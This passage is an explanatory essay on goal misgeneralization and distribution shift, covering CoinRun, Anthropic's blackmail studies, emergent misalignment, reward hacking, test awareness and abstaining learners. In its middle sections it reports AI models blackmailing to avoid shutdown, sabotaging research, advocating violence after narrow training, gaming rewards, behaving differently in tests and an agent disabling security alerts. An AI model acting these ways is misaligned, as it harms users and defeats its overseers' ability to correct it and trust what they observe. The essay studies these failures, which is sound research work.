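"Go to the end of the level" is only one description that fits the agent's behaviour. It might have been heading for the wall, for example. Langosco and colleagues tested this by examining the agent's two parts separately. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor.

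The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The researchers then built levels where the agent could walk through the wall. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. An actor that shared the critic's preference would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

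So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the actor had not even learned what the critic valued. Getting the critic to learn the right values might therefore not fix such failures, because the actor could still generalize badly.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a competent failure from a breakdown, which Mikulik had said was hard to do from behaviour. They compare two probabilities for the path τ that a system takes:

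p_agt(τ) = the probability of τ for a system that seeks some goal, averaged over possible goals

p_dev(τ) = the probability of τ for a system that follows some fixed policy, averaged over possible policies

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the test combined with p_agt(τ) being greater than p_dev(τ) on average. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path τ if the policy is seeking a goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the policy is not. They calculated both in a small grid world for an agent that went to where its goal used to be. Its path was about 8 million times as probable if it was seeking a goal as if it was not. For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started from a different square, the probability that it was seeking a goal was about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and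 they acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Following a partner that goes the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following a bad example while its reward fell. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and it could see the reward it received. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

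For the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, lost reward each time, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That was also a failure under shift, but a mostly harmless one, because an agent that does nothing scores about 0.

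The reward was correct here because it was never given for following anyone. Following a partner was a good way to reach the right spheres in training because the partner always knew the order. A separate part of the loss trained the agent to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. The new input was an unreliable partner. To respond well, the agent would have had to stop following the partner after losing reward, but training with reliable partners gave it no incentive to learn that.

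An agent can also cause the shift through its own actions. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them, so they concentrated on shields. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, which left less time for apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not make this mistake.

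An agent that chopped trees for reward had a similar problem while it was still learning. The trees grew back faster when more were left standing, so the best policy was to leave some. Early on, the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its reward. By the time it could chop well, it had cut down nearly every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. Restraint had always been the best policy under this reward, but the agent had not yet been in a situation where restraint made a difference.

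Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a language model, Gopher, without any reinforcement learning. They showed it ten worked examples. In each, a computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns, then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" All ten examples were correct, but they fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question".

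These results show that competent failures happen with correct rewards, but they do not measure how often. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence on this point, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

### Was InstructGPT's feedback correct?

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store is harder to classify. Training had clearly made the model more competent, since GPT-3, the model it came from, responded to the same question with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. The explanations that Shah and colleagues left open describe different failures. If harmful questions were rare in training, the model generalized badly to an unfamiliar kind of input. If the people who compared answers preferred the informative ones, the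 feedback was wrong and no shift was involved. If those people disagreed, the failure was partly due to label noise. Somebody with access to the training data could distinguish these cases by counting the harmful questions and checking which answers people preferred.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

More recent work on language models comes closer to an experiment, because developers can change the training data and measure how the models behave in situations the data did not cover. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and which kinds of training stopped it.

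They considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, which would be a wrong objective. The behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, such as coding. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

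Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. Almost all the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model worked on its own and used tools such as email. Further reinforcement learning reduced the bad behaviour, which would be unexpected if the rewards were encouraging it. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The name should not affect whether blackmail is acceptable, but the safety training had been about an assistant called Claude.

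On this account the training signal was correct as far as it went, the inputs were new, and the failure was one of generalization.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept for training only the responses in which it did nothing unethical. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

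| Additional training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that give users ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very much like the test. For the better version, the researchers asked the model to consider its ethical obligations when it wrote the responses, then removed that request before training. The responses in both versions showed the same action, but those in the second also gave the reasons for it. An AI that ignores a chance to cheat might be honest, or it might not have considered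 cheating. A response that explains the decision fits fewer interpretations, which may be why it taught the model more. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't have a complete explanation.

The last row is the most interesting for generalization. In these conversations the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI gives advice without using tools or taking any action. This data looked much less like the tests, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled them. The data's quality also mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

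The difference between the two approaches was greater outside the tests. In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Similarly, Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the tests and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in them, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 would have looked safer than it was if Anthropic had judged it by the blackmail test alone.

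That kind of narrow success is apparently common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update comes from an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. The results with ethical advice show that training can carry over to new situations, but finding a data set that achieved this required trying many.

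Anthropic uses a preference model trained on human judgements to score answers in reinforcement learning. When the researchers used its scores to choose the training examples, the result was even worse than 15%. They think the scores were a poor measure of response quality in these scenarios. As with Alice's terrain classifier on lava, we could call this either a bad reward or a failure of the preference model to generalize.

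### The same examples can teach different values

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model falls back on. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

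In terms of the two-bit example, this changes the learner's inductive bias but not the labels. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly by training two models on different documents and then on identical examples of how to behave. The models ended up with different values.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models learned from examples to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Earlier, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. Afterwards, the first model took pro-American positions on political questions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Both models had learned the cheese preferences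 correctly, but the examples fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each model extended to new subjects.

The method also reduced harmful behaviour in safety tests where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down, from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. Li and Wichers's team compared it with a method from OpenAI, which lowered the rates to 14% and 48%. The Decoder notes that nobody had yet tested whether the effect survives strong pressure from reinforcement learning, though the results with Claude's constitution are encouraging.

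More varied training data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to training conversations in which users make harmful requests. The model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were never useful and the requests stayed the same. Unlike the designers in CoinRun, who knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary, these researchers were guessing, but they had a good guess because the tests involved tools and the earlier training had not.

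### Narrow training that spreads too far

Kutasov and colleagues often failed to get good behaviour to spread. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that bad behaviour can spread unintentionally when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

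Whether the training signal was correct depends on what we compare it with. The examples were chosen to teach the model to write insecure code, so the labels were wrong by the standard of what users want. But none of the examples contained approval of violence, so the model's answers to the new questions depended on how it generalized. The papaya taster's case is different, because there a wrong label leads to the same wrong answer on similar fruit.

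Betley and colleagues' control experiment helps show what the model had generalized from. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. Insecure code is the right answer when a teacher asks for it, so nearly identical text was a correct label in the control and an incorrect one in the original experiment. A model might fit the original examples with a rule such as "write insecure code" or a broader one such as "work against the user", but the broader rule does not fit the security course examples.

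Emergent misalignment can also arise without wrong labels. Domingues and colleagues list later studies that produced it from individually harmless examples, including unpopular tastes in art and music. A fondness for badly played recorder solos is hard to call an error in the training signal, so if training on it leads to harmful answers to other questions, the fault lies almost entirely in the generalization.

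Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is predictable. They took 822 questions from real users and measured how far each was from the training examples, using the model's internal activations from before the harmful training. After the training, another model scored how evil the answers were. Questions closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. They averaged scores over groups of questions at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the training could predict how well-aligned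 the answers would be after it.

Under distribution shift, models usually perform worse the further inputs are from the training data. In this case distance limits the harm, because the training teaches harmful behavior and its influence weakens with distance. If the influence of good training weakens in the same way, that would help explain why training on blackmail scenarios had little effect in a wider audit. This explains less well why training on ethical advice succeeded, unless the model's activations for advice and blackmail are more similar than the two seem to a person.

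The format of the examples also made a large difference. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as computer code, and compared insecure code with an advice version. The advice format produced more misalignment than code with the same content, and the difference averaged 52.5%. They suggest this is because the evaluation questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

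Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. One account is that training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account by showing that removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding these directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The directions were common to four unrelated subjects.

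Li, Dai and colleagues found no such common direction once they included data in different formats. Directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the misalignment worse. They also found that asking a model to play an evil character does not produce the pattern with distance, so they doubt that harmful training amounts to a switch of persona. Domingues and colleagues think nobody can settle the matter yet, because each account rests on different models, data and training methods.

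Misalignment is also hard to measure, because a model that has lost some of its ability may give bad advice without any change in its aims. Mikulik drew this distinction between competence and alignment. Domingues and colleagues therefore test ability separately, leave out questions on the subject of the harmful training, and compare each model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so training on a narrow subject is not enough to cause it. The researchers also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

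### When a flawed reward spreads

Reward hacking, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job, can have the same effect. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products. Domingues and colleagues cite this study along with another in which models learned to hack rewards on harmless tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent evidence that reward hacking generalizes widely.

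This combines the two failures that people in the 2020 exchange wanted to separate. The training reward gave a good score to behaviour that nobody wanted, which is a wrong objective and can happen without any distribution shift. The model's later misbehaviour on unrelated tasks is a failure of generalization, because it occurs on new inputs that the reward never scored.

If designers fix the reward so that hacks no longer score well, the model has nothing harmful to generalize from. If they only improve how the model generalizes, it will still learn to hack wherever training rewards hacking. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their ethical advice or their stories to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it.

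This sequence could not start under the strict assumptions of the two-bit example, where a learner cannot game the loss. Reward hacking is therefore weak evidence about whether a correct objective is enough to teach the intended aim. CoinRun and the blackmail tests are more relevant to that question.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

All of these results come from tests, and models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so moving from a test to real use is a distribution shift. Suppose x2 is 0 when a situation looks artificial and 1 when it looks real. If developers train and test a model only in artificial situations, "obey the safety rules" and "obey the safety rules when x2 is 0" will get the same score, as x1 and XOR did. The usual worry is that a model might learn the second rule.

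OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a difference in the opposite direction. In a recent study, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test help explain the difference. For instance, a model might ignore a warning because it assumes the test is about finishing the task, though this is only one possible explanation.

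Kutasov and colleagues similarly think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If so, the tests may overstate how often the model would blackmail a real person. A scenario can look like fiction even to a model that has never seen it before. The models in their experiments could not have read about these tests, because their original training had finished before Anthropic published them.

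The tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better test results generally did better in real use too, even though the rates in testing and real use differed. Similarly, every model lost accuracy on the second ImageNet test set, but the better ones stayed ahead. Such tests are more useful for judging which of two models is safer than for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release.

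OpenAI tests new models under more realistic conditions by having them continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For tasks that involve tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses. This covers a wider range of situations, but a mistake in an imitated response can still reveal that the task is artificial. The company also monitors how its own staff use its models, which requires no imitation. For example, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took them to be messages. Real use can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them.

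It may also become harder to detect when a model recognizes a test. Researchers can look for remarks such as "this is probably a test" in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of an earlier model. The absence of such remarks is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model hasn't noticed the test.

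More capable models are also better at spotting invented data and planted obstacles. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep checking old tests against real use, even when the tests have not changed.

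## Can a learner tell when it has left its training data?

A designer who cannot guess which inputs the training set lacks could let the learner abstain on them, making it a *selective classifier*. The impossibility results assume that the learner must always answer, so they don't apply to a learner that can abstain. If a learner abstains on the even points, where rules A and B disagree, it makes no mistakes under either.

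### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner knows that those below some cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. The highest negative example in training is 0.4 and the lowest positive one is 0.7, so any cut-off above 0.4 and up to 0.7 fits the data. All of these cut-offs make 0.3 negative and 0.8 positive, so the learner can label both. Some make 0.5 negative and others make it positive, so the learner abstains on 0.5.

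The true rule is one of the consistent rules, so when they all agree, they are right. The learner therefore never makes a mistake, whatever the deployment distribution.

If the distribution stays the same, the learner also rarely abstains. A new input falls in the gap only if it is the highest negative or the lowest positive among the m training inputs and itself. Each of these m + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(m + 1), or 0.2% with 999 training examples. But if every deployment input lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the learner always abstains.

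A learner can answer only when all the rules consistent with its training data agree. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) studied this strategy as *perfect selective classification*. No learner that guarantees zero errors can answer more often, because if two consistent rules disagree about an input, either answer might be wrong.

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh (2008) proposed a version in which the learner also learns from abstaining. In their "knows what it knows" framework, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must either answer correctly or admit that it doesn't know, in which case it gets to see the label. If H is finite, each label it gets this way eliminates at least one rule that was consistent with the earlier labels, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. In the XOR example, only the rule x1 is left after the learner has abstained on both inputs with x2 = 1 and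 seen their labels.

A learner may have to abstain any number of times when learning a threshold on a continuous line. The inputs might arrive as 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 and so on, all positive, and the learner would have to abstain on each one. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues note in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when inputs can arrive in any order.

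### Rejecting single inputs

Requiring full agreement can also be too strict when nothing has shifted. Suppose the true rule is positive inside some interval and negative outside it, and the training set contains only negative examples. The interval could be empty or lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. The rules that fit these examples therefore disagree about every new input, so the learner can't classify any of them.

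Given a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than k of them and label everything else negative. The true interval lies within a single gap, so at most k deployment inputs in the sample get the wrong label.

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a general model, *PQ learning*. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and f belongs to H. It has to produce a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, both of these must hold:

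- the chance that an input from Q is in S and h gets it wrong is at most ε
- the chance that an input from P is outside S is at most ε

The limit on rejections applies to P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If P and Q don't overlap, the learner may have to reject every example from Q. The rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

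Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h in H that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule c in H that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

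Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule f agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always a candidate for c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted deployment inputs, f would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm could not stop. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so with enough data it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

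In the XOR example, Rejectron might start with XOR as h. It would then find x1, which agrees with XOR on the training data but disagrees on both deployment inputs, and reject both inputs. If it started with x1, it would find XOR and reject the same inputs.

With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, the guarantee is a rejection rate of at most ε* on P and an error rate of at most 2ε* on Q, where

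ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension. For thresholds, d is 1. With δ = 0.05 and a million inputs of each kind, the limits are 1.1% for rejections and 2.2% for errors. With 10,000 of each, they are 9.4% and 18.7%. Halving them takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning without noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some hypothesis spaces no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

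### Rejecting a whole deployment set

Rejectron needs a procedure for finding the best-fitting rule on any set of labelled examples, which can take an impractical amount of time even for simple hypothesis spaces. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods in a coarser model, known as *TDS learning*. Here the learner either accepts the whole deployment distribution and supplies a rule, or rejects it altogether. There are two requirements:

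- *Soundness.* If the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most ε on Q, with high probability.
- *Completeness.* If P and Q are the same, the learner accepts, with high probability.

In one method, the learner compares the deployment sample with the training data on the average of each feature and of each product of up to k features. If any average differs noticeably, it rejects the sample. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if all the averages match, two polynomials that are close in training are also close in deployment.

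In the XOR example, the average of x2 rises from 0 to 1, so this learner would reject the deployment set. It would also reject if the red pixel in the photographs of cats and dogs turned yellow, though that change is probably harmless. Completeness permits this because it only requires the learner to accept deployment sets with no shift.

Certifying a rule can be much harder than learning it. A rule on d bits is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. When training inputs are uniformly random, ordinary learning of monotone rules takes time exponential in roughly √d. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

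### Why the two models are equivalent

Running a PQ learner and counting the deployment inputs it rejects is an easy way to build a TDS learner. If the PQ learner rejects many, the training and deployment distributions must differ, and the TDS learner can reject the whole set. If it rejects few, the TDS learner can accept the set, since even wrong answers on all the rejected inputs would add little error.

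The other direction is more surprising, because a TDS learner does not identify which inputs caused it to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that this direction also holds, provided that the TDS learner works for every training distribution.

If the TDS learner accepts, its rule can be used on every input, and if it rejects, it has shown that it can tell the two distributions apart. Suppose it receives 1,000 unlabelled inputs, and accepts 99% of the time when they come from P but only 49% of the time when they come from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. If we keep the other 999 inputs fixed, the learner becomes a test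 of a single input, and is slightly more likely to accept one from P than one from Q.

One such test is almost useless, so the proof combines many of them into a branching network. Each test sends an input one way or the other, and the TDS learner runs again on the inputs that reach each branch. A branch ends when one of these happens:

- The TDS learner accepts the inputs there, so the PQ learner uses its rule.
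- Almost all the inputs there come from Q, so the PQ learner abstains.
- Almost all the inputs there come from P, so it can give any answer, because few deployment inputs will arrive.

The TDS learner has to handle whatever part of P reaches each branch, so the proof needs a learner that works for every training distribution.

### Do the hardness results still stand?

The equivalence means that, without assumptions about P, what is hard for PQ learners is also hard for TDS learners. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) had shown that PQ learning is exactly as hard as *reliable learning*. A reliable learner must avoid almost all false positives and still find nearly as many positives as the best rule in H that has no false positives. Its labels may come from a rule outside H.

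This makes PQ learning hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "x1 and x4 and not x7". A *DNF formula* joins several conjunctions with "or". If the true rule is a DNF formula with ten conjunctions, at least one of them covers at least a tenth of the positive inputs and has no false positives. A reliable learner for conjunctions could find a rule that does almost as well, remove the inputs it covers, and repeat until few positives are left. It would then have learned the DNF formula, and nobody knows how to learn DNF formulas efficiently for every distribution.

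A *halfspace* labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it is on. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of a region bounded by about 1/ε flat boundaries. Whether any efficient algorithm can learn a region with even two boundaries is a long-standing open question.

An open question is weaker evidence than a proof from a precise assumption, and one well-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis implied that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. An OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported. According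 to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the algorithm also works when each condition involves more variables, as long as their number is fixed.

The main evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn relies on a different assumption, which *On Learning vs. Refutation* describes. Under this assumption, for every power c there is some k such that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove that n^c random conditions, each on k of the n variables, have no solution. The new algorithm does not contradict this, because it is far slower than polynomial. With a million variables, exp(n/√log n) is e to a power of more than 200,000.

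*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves that reliable learning of halfspaces is hard if *learning with errors* is hard. Learning with errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. The paper assumes that solving this problem takes more than 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for every constant c above 0. An algorithm as fast as the new one for 3-SAT would still be too slow to contradict this assumption, but a much faster algorithm would remove the support for the result.

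One related result lost its support. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes a proof by Koch, Strassle and Tan that DNF formulas are hard to learn when the learner must output a DNF formula. The proof assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that also covers randomized algorithms.

| What is hard | Assumption | Does the refutation affect it? |
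|---|---|---|
| PQ and TDS learning of conjunctions | No polynomial-time proofs that random k-SAT problems have no solution | No |
| PQ and TDS learning of halfspaces | Learning with errors takes nearly exponential time | No |
| Learning DNF formulas when the answer must be one | Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes, the assumption is false |

### Known training distributions and label queries

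These results concern learners that must work for any training distribution. Much faster algorithms exist if P is known to have a convenient form. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for DNF formulas when the training inputs are uniformly random bits, an assumption that photographs and medical records don't meet. Its running time is d^O(log² s), where d is the number of bits and s is the size of the formula. The best earlier exponent was about √s. The algorithm first learns a rule. It then takes the inputs that the rule gives a particular label and repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average over them is much larger in deployment than in training. It rejects the inputs where that polynomial is largest.

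Klivans, Patel and colleagues found another way to avoid the difficulty for halfspaces. They let the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees any deployment inputs. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin. The learner picks random points in all directions, multiplies each by its label (1 or −1) and takes the average. The parts parallel to the boundary mostly cancel out, so the average is almost perpendicular to the boundary. The learner uses this direction to estimate where the boundary is, and answers only for inputs far enough from it that a small error in the estimate would not change the answer.

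If most of the training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner first stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them are far from the boundary. It then repeats the procedure on the inputs it still cannot label, until only a small fraction is left. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct under any deployment distribution, and it runs in polynomial time.

However, the learner may need to ask about inputs that would never occur. Earlier work found that a similar task takes exponentially many questions if the inputs must stay within a limited distance of the origin. A radiologist could not label a scan made of random pixels, so the method is better suited to simulators and other settings where a program supplies the label.

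### When an agent should ask for help

An agent's mistakes can be hard to undo, so abstention may matter more for agents than for classifiers. Benjamin Plaut argued in 2026 that many safety failures come from distribution shift. He reasons that developers would not normally deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly after deployment, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. He allows for exceptions, such as rare problems that testing missed and harm that arises only when several agents interact.

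Plaut thinks shift is unavoidable because the world keeps changing and may produce situations that did not exist during training. An agent also cannot always generalize correctly. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or unimportant, just as Alice's reward gave her robot no information about lava. A person could watch the robot all the time, but this becomes impractical with many agents, and people may react too slowly. He therefore wants agents to notice when they are uncertain, ask for help, and do something safe in the meantime.

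Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every option and learn from the results, which is unsafe if one of the options is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell prove that an agent can in principle avoid this danger by asking a mentor what to do. Over time, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is informative about similar ones, and that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

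An agent can ask its mentor many questions even if the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. If the number of questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. In later work, Sarah Liaw and Plaut replaced the mentor with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, but this needs stronger assumptions.

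### Detecting a moved coin

These guarantees do not show that practical detectors can recognise the shifts that matter. In 2024, Tu Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut, tested several detectors on CoinRun and the maze game, where agents had learned to go to a location instead of to the coin or the cheese. The agent could ask for help from a mentor trained on the changed levels. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were ineffective. The simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better.

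This may be because a level with a moved coin contains familiar coins, walls and enemies, and only their arrangement has changed. The agent also has no reason to hesitate, because running right always worked in training. But training levels ended when the agent reached the far wall, so a level that continues after that point is unusually long, which a clock can measure.

A time limit works in CoinRun because the failure causes a harmless delay. A time limit would not have stopped InstructGPT from explaining how to steal from a grocery store, or a robot from driving into lava.

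Language models have some information about their own uncertainty. In a study of multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are well calibrated after its original training on text, so answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Later training to make the model a chatbot breaks this calibration, but answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right.

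Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents act on signs of danger. They studied quitting rather than asking a mentor for help, because it was unclear who the mentor should be. By default, the agents tended to carry on even when a task was risky. The researchers then told the agents they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

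Such a large gain from a few sentences of text suggests that the agents could recognise some risks but did not stop without permission. However, the experiment tells us little about whether agents can detect shift, because a task can look dangerous even when it is familiar. Shift can also occur without any sign of danger, as it did when the coin was moved.

### Learning when to stop

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The learner sees what the expert did in the training environment. In the deployment environment, it sees only the situations the expert passed through, as when a driving system learns from dashcam videos that don't record the steering. The learner must produce a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in deployment it should do nearly as well as the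 expert until it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps the policies that match every demonstration and picks one of them to follow. It also picks a small set of others as validators and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

A small set of validators is enough. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy the agent is following, so the chance that the further policy disagrees before any validator does is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that there is a way to choose validators so that nearly the same bound holds for any fixed policy that fits the data. The expert's policy fits the data, so the agent usually stops before it departs from what the expert would do.

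The number of validators does not depend on the task's length. If Rejectron ran separately at each step, the required number of demonstrations would grow with the square of the task's length, so a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as many as a one-step task. SeqRejectron avoids this growth if the total cost of a run stays bounded.

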